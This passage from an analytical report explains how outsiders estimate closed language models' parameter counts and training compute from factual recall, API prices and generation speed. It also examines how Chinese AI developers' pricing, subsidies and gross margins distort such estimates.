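In most rows the lower bound is compatible with the estimate, since a bound can be far below an estimate without contradicting it. The exception is Sonnet 4, whose lower bound is more than twice the top of the estimated range. Sonnet 4's refusals probably made the estimate too low, and the bound helps correct it.

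The methods also rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 is larger than Opus 4.6 on Li's line, but Nikolić's bound for Opus is almost four times the one for GPT-4.1. Lucky guesses may have raised GPT-4.1's recall, and Nikolić's bound for it would be too low if OpenAI had trained it not to recite books. Neither company has disclosed the sizes, so outsiders can't tell which ranking is more accurate.

A third method, from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also uses response times. It estimated the size of open models with more than three billion parameters to within 53%.

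### Alibaba's closed models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released the parameters of many of their flagship models, so outsiders rarely need to estimate how large those models are. The methods are more useful for closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen Max series. Li estimates that Qwen3 Max has 606 billion parameters (189 billion to 1.9 trillion) and Qwen3.7 Max has 887 billion (277 billion to 2.8 trillion). Nikolić's lower bound for a version between them, Qwen3.6 Max Preview, is 104 billion.

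Alibaba also publishes open-weight models, so an analyst can check the methods on Alibaba models of known size. In Li's test, Qwen models with 397, 235 and 122 billion parameters were estimated at 356, 83 and 216 billion. The errors are within the stated interval, but two estimates are too low and one is too high, so they don't suggest a simple correction for Qwen Max.

Two tests give conflicting evidence on whether Qwen Max is larger than the open 397-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.7 Max recalled more facts than the open model (71% against 65%), which suggests that it is larger. But in Nikolić's test, Qwen3.6 Max Preview recalled famous texts less well, giving a point estimate of 96 billion parameters against 156 billion for the open model. Alibaba may have made the 3.7 version larger, or differences in training may have affected recall of facts and recall of texts differently. The evidence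 supports only a rough range for Qwen Max's size, from a few hundred billion to a few trillion parameters.

### From size to training compute

Training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens, and recall reveals neither directly. An analyst has to add two assumptions:

training compute ≈ 6 × total parameters × active share × training tokens

For Qwen3.7 Max, the estimated total is 887 billion, within 3.2x. The open Qwen mixtures use between about 4% of their parameters for each token (17 of 397 billion) and 10% (3 of 30 billion). The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 6.3%, within 1.6x. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 35 trillion, so 30 trillion within 2x is a reasonable guess for a recent flagship. The central estimate is then

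6 × 887 × 10⁹ × 0.063 × 30 × 10¹² = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the three ranges are 90% intervals and the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as

√(0.51² + 0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.62

The compute estimate could therefore be off by a factor of 10^0.62, or about 4.2, in either direction, which gives an interval of 2.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all three errors reached their limits in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 10. Knowing the exact number of tokens would only reduce the factor from 4.2 to 3.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the model's size. If Qwen3.7 Max were dense, training it would have taken 16 times the central estimate, although Alibaba's largest open models are mixture-of-experts models.

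Nikolić's lower bound helps little in this calculation. A model with 104 billion total parameters might use only 4 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Llama 2-70B.

Epoch AI's *open vs closed model performance* estimates GLM-4's training compute at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the guessed 200 billion parameters and the ten trillion training tokens that the developer disclosed. This estimate treats all the parameters as active. If GLM-4 were a mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would be a tenth as large.

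### New training run or update?

Wrong answers can also help show whether a developer trained a new model from scratch or updated an old one, which makes a large difference to the compute. Li took the obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models gave the same wrong answer. The share was typically 30 to 55% for versions built on the same parameters, while the median for models from different developers was zero.

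DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 shared 23% of their wrong answers, and V3.1 and V3.2 shared 33%, so DeepSeek probably kept training the same base model. An analyst who counted each release as a full training run would have counted the original pretraining three times. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 shared only 1%, which fits their known sizes. GLM-4.7 has 358 billion parameters and GLM-5 has 744 billion, so GLM-5 is unlikely to be a simple update.

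Many of these comparisons involve few questions (7 to 71 in the cases Li examined within developers' model families), so a single result is weak evidence. Sturb and LawrenceC expect comparisons within one developer's models to be fairly robust. They trust comparisons between developers less, because the grading rewards some styles of answer over others. This weakens Li's finding that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50% of its wrong answers with each of four models from other developers, which Li reads as a sign of heavy training on several models' outputs.

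## What do price and generation speed reveal about a model?

Unlike factual recall, API price and generation speed depend on how much computation each token takes, so they offer some evidence about active parameters. Anyone can look up a price or time an answer, but both also depend on the operator's chips, software and commercial choices.

### The cost of a token

At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If an H100 sustains 40% of its 16-bit peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then

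tokens per second = 4 × 10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 2,000

At a rent of $2 an hour, the cost is

$2 / (3,600 × 2,000) × 10⁶ = $0.28 per million tokens

This cost is a lower bound because it counts only arithmetic. It is proportional to active parameters, at $0.0028 per million tokens for each billion. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens and does not lose money on them, its model can have at most about 3.6 trillion active parameters.

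The floor also depends on the GPU's rental price. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* put the price of an H100 in February 2026 at a little over $1 an hour on a three-year contract and $6.88 an hour on demand from Amazon. For the same model, the floor would be about $0.14 at the first rate and $0.96 at the second.

### Why real costs are higher

The floor leaves out the time that decode spends reading parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats reading and arithmetic as simultaneous, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a dense model on one chip,

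time per token = max(bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch / FLOP/s)

An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8-bit format, takes up 70 gigabytes, so reading it once takes 21 milliseconds. The chip must read the whole model to generate each token, so a single user gets 47 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost nearly $12. The same reading can serve 300 users at once, which lowers the cost per token about 300-fold. At that batch size the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so a larger batch would make every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token further.

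Operators rarely get the full saving. In Erdil's more detailed model, a 16-bit Llama 3 70B that generates 83 tokens per second for each user costs $0.70 per million tokens. The arithmetic alone would cost $0.11 at full utilization. Much of the difference comes from communication between chips. A large model has to be split across several chips, which exchange results at every layer and wait for one another.

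Long conversations add a cost that batching cannot spread across users. To generate each new token, the chips also read stored data about the earlier tokens, which is separate for each user. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 gigabytes for each new token, which costs $6.06 in H100 time per million new tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading the same amount of context costs about a sixth as much.

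Most providers charge the same price per token for short and long requests, so the price reflects an average length that outsiders don't know. OpenAI partly departs from this by doubling the input price and raising the output price by half for requests above 272,000 input tokens to its GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's price for Claude stays flat. When Epoch AI measured how long these models take to begin answering, the delay for two GPT-5.6 models grew more than proportionally with prompt length, while the Claude models behaved very differently. Epoch AI cautions that prices don't necessarily follow costs.

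Idle chips can raise the cost more than any of this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the cost of serving Mixtral 8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, on two H100s at different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25. Across three models in two number formats, the cost at the lightest load was 17.5 to 36 times the cost at saturation. Large developers probably run much closer to saturation because their traffic is steadier and, as mlechner points out, they can fill quiet hours with research and training.

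### From a price to a size

To estimate active parameters from a price, an analyst has to divide out these extra costs and the developer's profit:

active parameters in billions ≈ price per million tokens / (0.0028 × overhead × markup)

The overhead is the actual cost of serving divided by the arithmetic floor. It is 3.6 for the Llama example above and about 11 for DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens per second, so a reasonable guess is 6, to within a factor of two. The markup is harder to guess. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) concludes only that OpenAI probably sold the original GPT-4 at between one and ten times the cost of serving it.

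With an overhead of 6 and a markup of 3, a price of $10 implies about 200 billion active parameters. If the markup is uncertain by 3x and the errors in overhead and markup are independent, the estimate could be off by 3.7x, so the range is about 55 to 730 billion. If the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, within a factor of 2, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of about 4.4. This is about as uncertain as the recall-based estimate for Qwen3.7 Max, although the sources of error are different. If the developer sells below cost, the model could have more than 730 billion active parameters.

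Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens because decode uses the chips' arithmetic capacity less efficiently than prefill does. Erdil calculates that input should cost about a third as much as output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge three to five times as much for output as for input, according to MIRI, but some companies that host open-weight models charge the same for both. In principle, the input price should track the number of active parameters more closely than the output price does, because prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic.

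### How speed limits size

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a model can write:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Eight H100s can together read 26.4 terabytes per second. If they generate 100 tokens per second for a user, they can read at most 264 gigabytes per token. That much memory holds 132 billion parameters in 16-bit format, 264 billion in 8-bit or 528 billion in 4-bit.

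For a mixture of experts, the batch determines whether this limit applies to active or total parameters. If a model routes each token to one in s of its experts, and the routing is random, a batch of b tokens uses a share of the experts equal to

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

If each token uses 1 in 32 experts (s = 32), a single token uses 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 tokens uses 64%, and a batch of 128 uses 98%. So a model's speed in ordinary service mainly limits how many total parameters it could have.

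Real systems fall far short of the bandwidth limit. SemiAnalysis calculated that eight Nvidia B200s, with a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, could in theory generate 3,047 tokens per second for one user of Z.ai's GLM-5 in 4-bit format. With requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the fastest conventional system reached 181 tokens per second, and specialized software reached 340 in 8-bit format. An outsider who knew the hardware and measured 340 tokens per second would have concluded that GLM-5 reads at most 188 gigabytes per token, when it actually reads about 42 at that precision.

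Chips fall short of their theoretical performance mostly because of fixed delays, such as starting each operation and synchronizing them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that a theoretical calculation overestimated performance by 5x on average across 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. To match the tests, Epoch AI had to assume that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, and that every step took an extra 5 milliseconds.

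Speed can reveal little about a large model on new hardware. In 4-bit format, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, at 30% of its bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, reads them in 2.9 milliseconds. With the fixed delay, a step takes 7.9 milliseconds, which gives 127 tokens per second. A model twice as large would take 10.8 milliseconds and generate 93 tokens per second. Doubling the size therefore slows the model by only 27%, and an operator could cause the same slowdown by using a larger batch.

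*Speculative decoding* loosens the limit further. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each proposal has an 80% chance of acceptance and the draft model proposes four at a time, one pass yields an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95 tokens

The chips then read the large model's parameters only about once for every three tokens. In Erdil's calculations, the technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1-405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost per token. An outsider who didn't know about it would underestimate the model's size.

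New hardware can mislead in the same way. OpenAI offers a version of its Codex programming model at 1,000 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. On eight H100s, a model running at that speed could read at most 26 gigabytes from memory per token. But a Cerebras system has about 800 times the memory bandwidth of eight H100s, so that limit doesn't apply.

### Trading speed for cost

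An operator can make a model faster by splitting it across more chips, since each then has fewer parameters to read. But communication takes longer as the number of chips grows, so beyond some point adding more slows the model down. Operators also gain speed by using smaller batches, but this raises the cost per token. The table gives the combinations of speed and cost that Erdil considers efficient for customers who value speed, assuming H100s at $2 an hour and speculative decoding.

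| Model | Total parameters | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 61 | $4.53 | 100 |

DeepSeek-V3 is about as fast as a dense model a tenth of its size, but costs four times as much to serve. It costs nearly as much as Llama 3.1-405B, which has 11 times as many active parameters. An analyst who has both price and speed can rule out more possibilities than with either alone, but still needs to know whether the model is a mixture of experts. (DeepSeek's own, much slower service would cost about $0.30 per million output tokens in decode at the same rent.)

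For dense models, Erdil gives a rule of thumb that the achievable speed falls with the square root of the parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion one, which agreed with the fastest services on Nvidia chips. To infer size from speed, an analyst has to reverse the rule:

size ratio = (speed ratio)²

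Any error in the speed comparison is therefore squared. If one model runs twice as fast because of better software, it will appear to be a quarter of its true size.

The operator's choice alone can account for a difference that large. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced each chip's output from 5,900 to 200. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) cites the "fast modes" that developers now sell as evidence that users will pay for such speeds. Keenable's *The newest closed models charge anywhere from 12 cents to $150* (2026) found that batch services, which are for customers who can wait, usually cost half the normal price.

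Many services now run at similar speeds regardless of model size. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI found about 35 tokens per second for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 30 to 35 for GPT-5.5 and 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7, though it thinks GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI considers 35 tokens per second roughly the minimum that users find acceptable, so these speeds may mostly reflect what customers will tolerate.

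### The 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, Epoch AI, December 2024) gives the best-known size estimates of this kind: about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which generated at most about 55 tokens per second. GPT-4o cost $10 and generated 100 to 150 tokens per second. The most likely explanation for GPT-4o being both cheaper and faster was that it was a smaller model.

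Erdil then calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o had to be around an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second and still earn OpenAI a plausible profit. An eighth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion, warning that the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2.

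The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller than the original GPT-4 was weaker. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second. With a very well optimized system, a provider might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that price and speed. Erdil estimated a smaller size because Anthropic probably charged a large markup and because Sonnet slowed down little with 100,000 tokens of context. Without the assumption about markup, the price and speed would have allowed a model more than four times as large as Erdil's estimate.

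Neither company has disclosed the sizes, so later evidence tests the estimates only indirectly. One indirect test is to apply the method to models of known size. Erdil's 2025 paper reports that the leading host of Llama 3 70B generated text faster at its price than the calculations allowed, even assuming 8-bit parameters. The results matched only after Erdil added speculative decoding. Without it, an outsider would have underestimated the model's size. If the 2024 calculations also left it out, the GPT-4o estimate is probably too low.

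A few months after the 2024 article, MIRI used the prices of open models to calculate the largest dense model that a host could serve at a given price without losing money. The results were 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erdil's figures are compatible with these ceilings, but the ceilings are too high to be much of a test.

Factual recall is a somewhat better test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses it to estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next version of Sonnet, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, with a range of roughly 350 billion to 3.5 trillion. If Anthropic kept the size the same between versions, 400 billion is possible but near the bottom of that range. The paper says that estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of 2 or more and that its own are more uncertain still, so the two methods don't clearly disagree.

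Erdil also forecast, with 80% confidence, that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Prices weakly support this for at least one later model, GPT-5.5. In May 2026, it cost $30 per million output tokens, and Kimi K2.6 cost $4. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI kept half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot charged close to cost for Kimi K2.6. Under those guesses, GPT-5.5 would cost 3.75 times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6. If cost were proportional to total parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 3.8 trillion, roughly twice GPT-4's reported size. But the result depends heavily on the two guessed margins, and GPT-5.5 appeared about a year after the models Erdil had in mind.

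### One model, many prices

Many companies host the same open-weight models, so we can check how closely price follows size. MIRI compared hosts' prices in the winter of 2024–25, using a blend of three input tokens to one output token. For Llama 3.1-70B, the cheapest host charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. For Llama 3.1-405B, prices ran from $0.90 to $9.50.

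Size predicted price much better within a single company's price list. At Deep Infra, a low-cost host, it accounted for 90% of the variation in price. At Amazon, however, Llama 3 70B cost four times as much as Llama 3.1-70B, though the two are the same size.

MIRI also fitted a line to the lowest price for each dense model, on the theory that competition pushes the cheapest hosts close to cost:

lowest price per million tokens ≈ $0.03 + $0.002 × parameters in billions

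Estimating Llama 3.1-70B's size from its lowest price gives 85 billion parameters, close to the true 70 billion. The median price gives 335 billion, almost five times the true size, and the highest gives more than 1.4 trillion. A closed model usually has only one or a few sellers, so an outsider can't tell whether its price is comparable to an open model's lowest price or its highest. Even the lowest prices may not cover costs, since some hosts may accept losses to gain customers.

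For mixture-of-experts models, the lowest prices mostly fell between what dense models of their active and total sizes would cost, perhaps closer to the total. Two of the five models cost more than a dense model of their total size would. Patil's measurements, which cover only three models, suggest instead that active parameters largely determine the cost at saturation. The two findings are compatible if commercial hosts run at lighter loads or smaller batches, where reading the parameters accounts for more of the cost.

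A later study, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), found much less variation in price. It used data for the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs requests to different hosts. For popular open-weight models, most hosts listed prices within 5% of the developer's own. Among large models, price did not rise consistently with total parameters, and models with similar active parameter counts could have quite different prices.

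Hosts may be copying the developer's price, so their agreement is not independent evidence of what a model costs to serve. If Moonshot set a low price for strategic reasons, dozens of hosts might copy it. Hosts that undercut the official price and stay in business are better evidence.

Speed varied far more than price among these hosts. AI Ping raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over DeepSeek's own service by choosing among the hosts. Under the square-root rule, that speedup would suggest a model 3.6 times smaller. Several of the study's authors work for AI Ping's operator, which benefits from differences between hosts, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.

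### Why the date of a price matters

Prices also fall quickly over time. *The Price of Progress* tracked the cost of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to late 2025, rather than the price per token, because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many more tokens. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 31x a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7x in the lowest. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that the expected cost of a correct answer to a complex quantitative problem roughly halved every few months.

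At a rate of 5x to 10x a year, the price of a given score falls by 2.9x to 4.6x in eight months. Suppose an American model launched at $10 per million tokens, and a Chinese model with the same score and token use launched eight months later at $3. The general decline in prices could account for the whole difference, but an analyst who ignored the dates might conclude that the Chinese model was a third of the size.

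However, the published rate of price decline can't be used directly to correct an estimate of model size. Prices fall partly because newer models reach the same score with fewer active parameters, which is what the analyst wants to detect. The rest of the decline comes from cheaper chips, better serving software and lower markups. Comparing the two models' prices on the same day removes much of the effect of chips and software, provided that both developers have access to similar hardware, which may not be true for Chinese laboratories.

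A developer can also change the price of an existing model. The programmer Simon Willison noted that when Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, it scheduled both to double in price on December 1, 2026. An analyst who applied the same formula to either model's price before and after that date would estimate twice as many active parameters the second time, even though the model was the same.

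## When does a price reflect strategy instead of cost?

To get from a price to a number of active parameters, an analyst has to assume a markup over the cost of serving the model. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate is off by the same ratio:

estimated size / true size = true markup / assumed markup

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters. With H100s at $2 an hour and the overhead of 6 used above, it costs $1.68 per million tokens to serve. Its developer charges $0.84, half the cost, to win customers. An analyst who assumes a markup of 3 would infer that the model has 17 billion active parameters. If the developer instead charged $10.08, six times the cost, the same analyst would infer 200 billion.

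If the model is open-weight, its size is public, and the analyst will misjudge the developer's efficiency instead. At a price of $0.84, the assumed markup implies a serving cost of $0.28, which is the cost of the arithmetic alone, so the developer would look six times as efficient as it is. At $10.08, it would look half as efficient as it is. Either mistake also distorts the estimate of the serving fleet, because a more efficient developer needs fewer chips for the same traffic.

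### Below which cost?

A developer can lose money overall and still make a profit on its tokens. After the direct costs of providing its service, MiniMax had a gross profit of $20.8 million on revenue of about $117 million in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026). But it also spent $297 million on research and development, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Its prices covered the cost of serving but fell far short of its full cost. Estimating a model's size from its price uses only the cost of serving, so a company's net loss doesn't imply that its prices make its models look too small.

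Marginal cost, the cost of serving one more token, can be lower than average cost. A developer with idle chips pays little more than the electricity, so it can gain from selling tokens at quiet hours for less than their average cost. When all its chips are busy, it has to rent more or take some away from research to serve more tokens. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) points out that an ordinary app's ten-millionth user costs almost nothing to serve, while every token takes chip time and power. A developer that prices below marginal cost loses more money the more it sells, so it needs another source of money to cover the loss.

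### Who covers the loss

Independent laboratories that price below cost rely mostly on investors to cover the loss. According to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by 虎嗅网, private investors put about 9 billion yuan into Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, the four raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in equity, a total that also includes public share sales.

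Large technology companies can use profits from other businesses to sell models below cost. *China's cheap AI flood*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, argues that Chinese laboratories sell models at a loss to bring developers to their parent companies' cloud platforms, where they will pay for computing and support. This can apply to Alibaba or Tencent, but not to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have no parent company with a cloud platform. The large companies also have limited money to cover such losses. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

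Competition for market share gives both kinds of company a reason to accept losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open weights speed up the adoption of Chinese models, which helps their developers improve them and attracts more users. In the spring of 2026, the phone maker Xiaomi offered 100 trillion free tokens for its MiMo models. If serving a million tokens costs $0.10, the whole offer would cost $10 million, a modest marketing budget for a company of Xiaomi's size.

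Chinese local governments also provide free or discounted computing, for example through vouchers that cover part of a company's chip rental bill. Fortune (2026) lists state support among the reasons for Chinese laboratories' low costs, though Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to remain focused on chips rather than the laboratories.

Subsidized computing is harder to detect than selling at a loss, because the subsidy lowers the developer's own costs. If a city pays half of a developer's chip rent, the developer can charge 30% less than the full cost of the service and still report a gross margin of 29%. A discount on chips rented from a parent company has the same effect.

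### The price war of 2026

Prices in China were rising in the spring of 2026. *The Price War Is Over*, a newsletter article about increases by Chinese cloud companies, argued that subsidized pricing was no longer viable at the volumes customers were using. Then DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%. On May 22 it said it would make this promotional price permanent on June 1, according to 虎嗅网's *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱* (2026). Output cost $0.87 per million tokens after the cut, which implies $3.48 before it.

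The same article attributes the low price to a 73% fall in DeepSeek's serving cost, from better algorithms and adaptation to Chinese chips. If the cost fell that much over the same period, the markup hardly changed.

*DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to follow with price cuts of their own. In May, Xiaomi announced permanent cuts of up to 99%, and in June, Tencent's cloud service cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%.

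These maximum figures can mislead. DeepSeek had also cut its price for cached input to a tenth. Cached input is text that the system has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation. A 75% discount and a cut to a tenth together lower the price by 97.5%, which is exactly Tencent's maximum, so Tencent probably copied DeepSeek's price list. Reusing stored text takes hardly any arithmetic, so its price is almost no evidence of how many active parameters a model has. An analyst should compare the prices of output or uncached input instead.

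By August, demand for tokens exceeded supply at peak hours, according to *大模型企业词元定价模式变了 你的AI账单要变了* (央视财经, 2026), from China's state broadcaster. DeepSeek, which had announced a peak-hour surcharge in June, raised all its prices on August 17. A million output tokens from V4 Pro now cost $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times (张, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*). The earlier "permanent" price had lasted eleven weeks. For the smaller V4 Flash, peak prices rose by 200% for uncached input and 350% for output (智东西, *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿*, 2026). An analyst who treated these prices as a measure of cost would have wrongly concluded that V4 Pro had become 4.6 times as large.

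Other developers also looked for more revenue. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, describes reports of higher prices and new commercial licenses. Cloud companies that host open-weight Chinese models usually pay the developer nothing, but in August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. If hosts pay such a share, their prices will overstate serving costs slightly more than before.

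Prices fell again in September, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and lowered its prices for output and cached input. The model's new design needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory to store earlier tokens, so this time a technical change could account for at least part of the cut.

### How companies choose a price

The best account of these pricing decisions comes from the Chinese business publication LatePost, which interviewed employees of several developers. Zhou (2026) translated and adapted it in November as *The Price of Intelligence*. The account divides developers into those that start from cost when setting prices, such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and a larger group that starts from the market.

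DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aims to recover its spending on equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, revenue over its lifetime will be six times its cost:

gross margin = 1 − 10/60 = 83%

The calculation leaves out research, sales and salaries. It also shows that a price "based on cost" can be six times the cost.

Developers in the larger group first measure what a new model costs to run under a realistic load. They then choose a price band for it based on independent evaluations, feedback from early customers and competitors' prices, so the price depends heavily on how well the model performs. An analyst who averages an estimate based on such a price with one based on benchmarks is not combining independent estimates, because the benchmark scores influenced both.

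### Telling subsidy from efficiency

One way to check whether a price reflects cost is to compare it with what independent hosts charge for the same open-weight model. A host that rents its chips at market rates and has no other product to promote can't sell below cost for long, so if several such hosts match the developer's price for months, that price probably covers the cost of serving. DeepSeek's price seems to pass this test, judging by how closely hosts' prices agreed in late 2025, though hosts that copied its price list may have been accepting losses. A host's higher price doesn't prove that the developer is subsidizing its own, because a large developer can fill bigger batches and run its chips more cheaply.

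Gross margins are more direct evidence, because they convert into the markup that the analyst needs:

markup = 1 / (1 − gross margin)

DeepSeek isn't listed on a stock exchange, but The Information, a technology news site, obtained figures from people with knowledge of its finances. According to those figures, the API's gross margin was 82.9% from January to July 2026, close to Liang's target, and serving costs were 17% of API revenue. The 75% price cut was in force in June and July. Even if revenue had not grown, those two months would have brought in 29% of the period's revenue. DeepSeek would therefore have covered its serving costs in June and July even if all of the period's serving costs had fallen in them. The low price seems to reflect efficiency rather than subsidy.

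DeepSeek's API margin depends on how much of its spending on AI infrastructure it assigns to the API. That spending was about 11 billion yuan in the same seven months, 23 times the company's revenue. DeepSeek's gross margin for the whole company was only 44.6%. The free chatbot probably explains much of the difference between the two margins, in which case DeepSeek was subsidizing the chatbot while making a large profit on the API.

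Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Z.ai's gross margin fell from 50.0% in the first half of 2025 to 26.4% a year later, according to 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). The company attributed the fall to a shift from installing models on customers' machines to its cloud service, where margins were still low. 杨 (2026), in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*, reports that the cloud margin had turned from negative to positive. So Z.ai had been selling its cloud service for less than it cost to provide, but had stopped doing so by 2026.

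Z.ai's accounts also put limits on the new cloud margin. Gross profit was 252 million yuan, and the cloud service brought in 825 million of the 954 million yuan in revenue. The cloud margin would have been 31% if the rest of the business had made no gross profit, and 15% if the rest had been pure profit.

MiniMax's margin was 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier but down from 33.7% in the previous half-year. That figure includes its consumer apps, which earned more than a third of its revenue, so the margin on its API alone could be higher or lower, possibly even negative.

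The table shows how far off a size estimate would be if an analyst assumed a markup of 3 for every developer. It includes the American figures that 张 and 虎嗅网 give for comparison.

| Developer and business | Period | Gross margin | Actual markup | Error in estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, API | January–July 2026 | 82.9% | 5.8 | 1.9x too large |
| Anthropic, API | 2026 | over 80% | over 5 | at least 1.7x too large |
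| Anthropic, whole company | 2026 (forecast) | 63% | 2.7 | 1.1x too small |
| OpenAI, whole company | First quarter of 2026 | 39% | 1.6 | 1.8x too small |
| Z.ai, cloud service | First half of 2026 | 15–31% | 1.2–1.4 | 2.1–2.6x too small |
| MiniMax, whole company | First half of 2026 | 17.9% | 1.2 | 2.5x too small |

Company-wide figures can include the cost of free users, so they may understate the markup on the API. Even so, all the errors are within the factor of three allowed earlier for the markup. Surprisingly, DeepSeek had a much higher margin than Z.ai while charging a fifth as much for output ($0.87 against $4.40 for GLM-5.2), so the price gap understates the difference in their serving costs.

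Margins also help in interpreting the gap between Chinese and American prices. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, 29 times DeepSeek's price before the August increase. If both companies earn about 80% on their APIs, markup explains almost none of that gap, and Opus 5 costs far more to serve. TechNode (2026) gives two possible reasons. Some Chinese mixture-of-experts models use at most about 10% of their parameters for each token, against an estimated 15 to 30% for some American ones, and leading Chinese providers keep more than 70% of their GPU capacity in use, against an industry norm of 40 to 50%. If two models have the same total size, but one uses 10% of its parameters on GPUs that are 70% utilized and the other uses 20% on GPUs that are 45% utilized, their costs would differ by a factor of 3.1. The remaining factor of nine would have to come from a larger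 model, more expensive hardware or different margins on individual models. This split is rough because the American parameter shares are guesses about closed models.

### Does the price survive rising demand?

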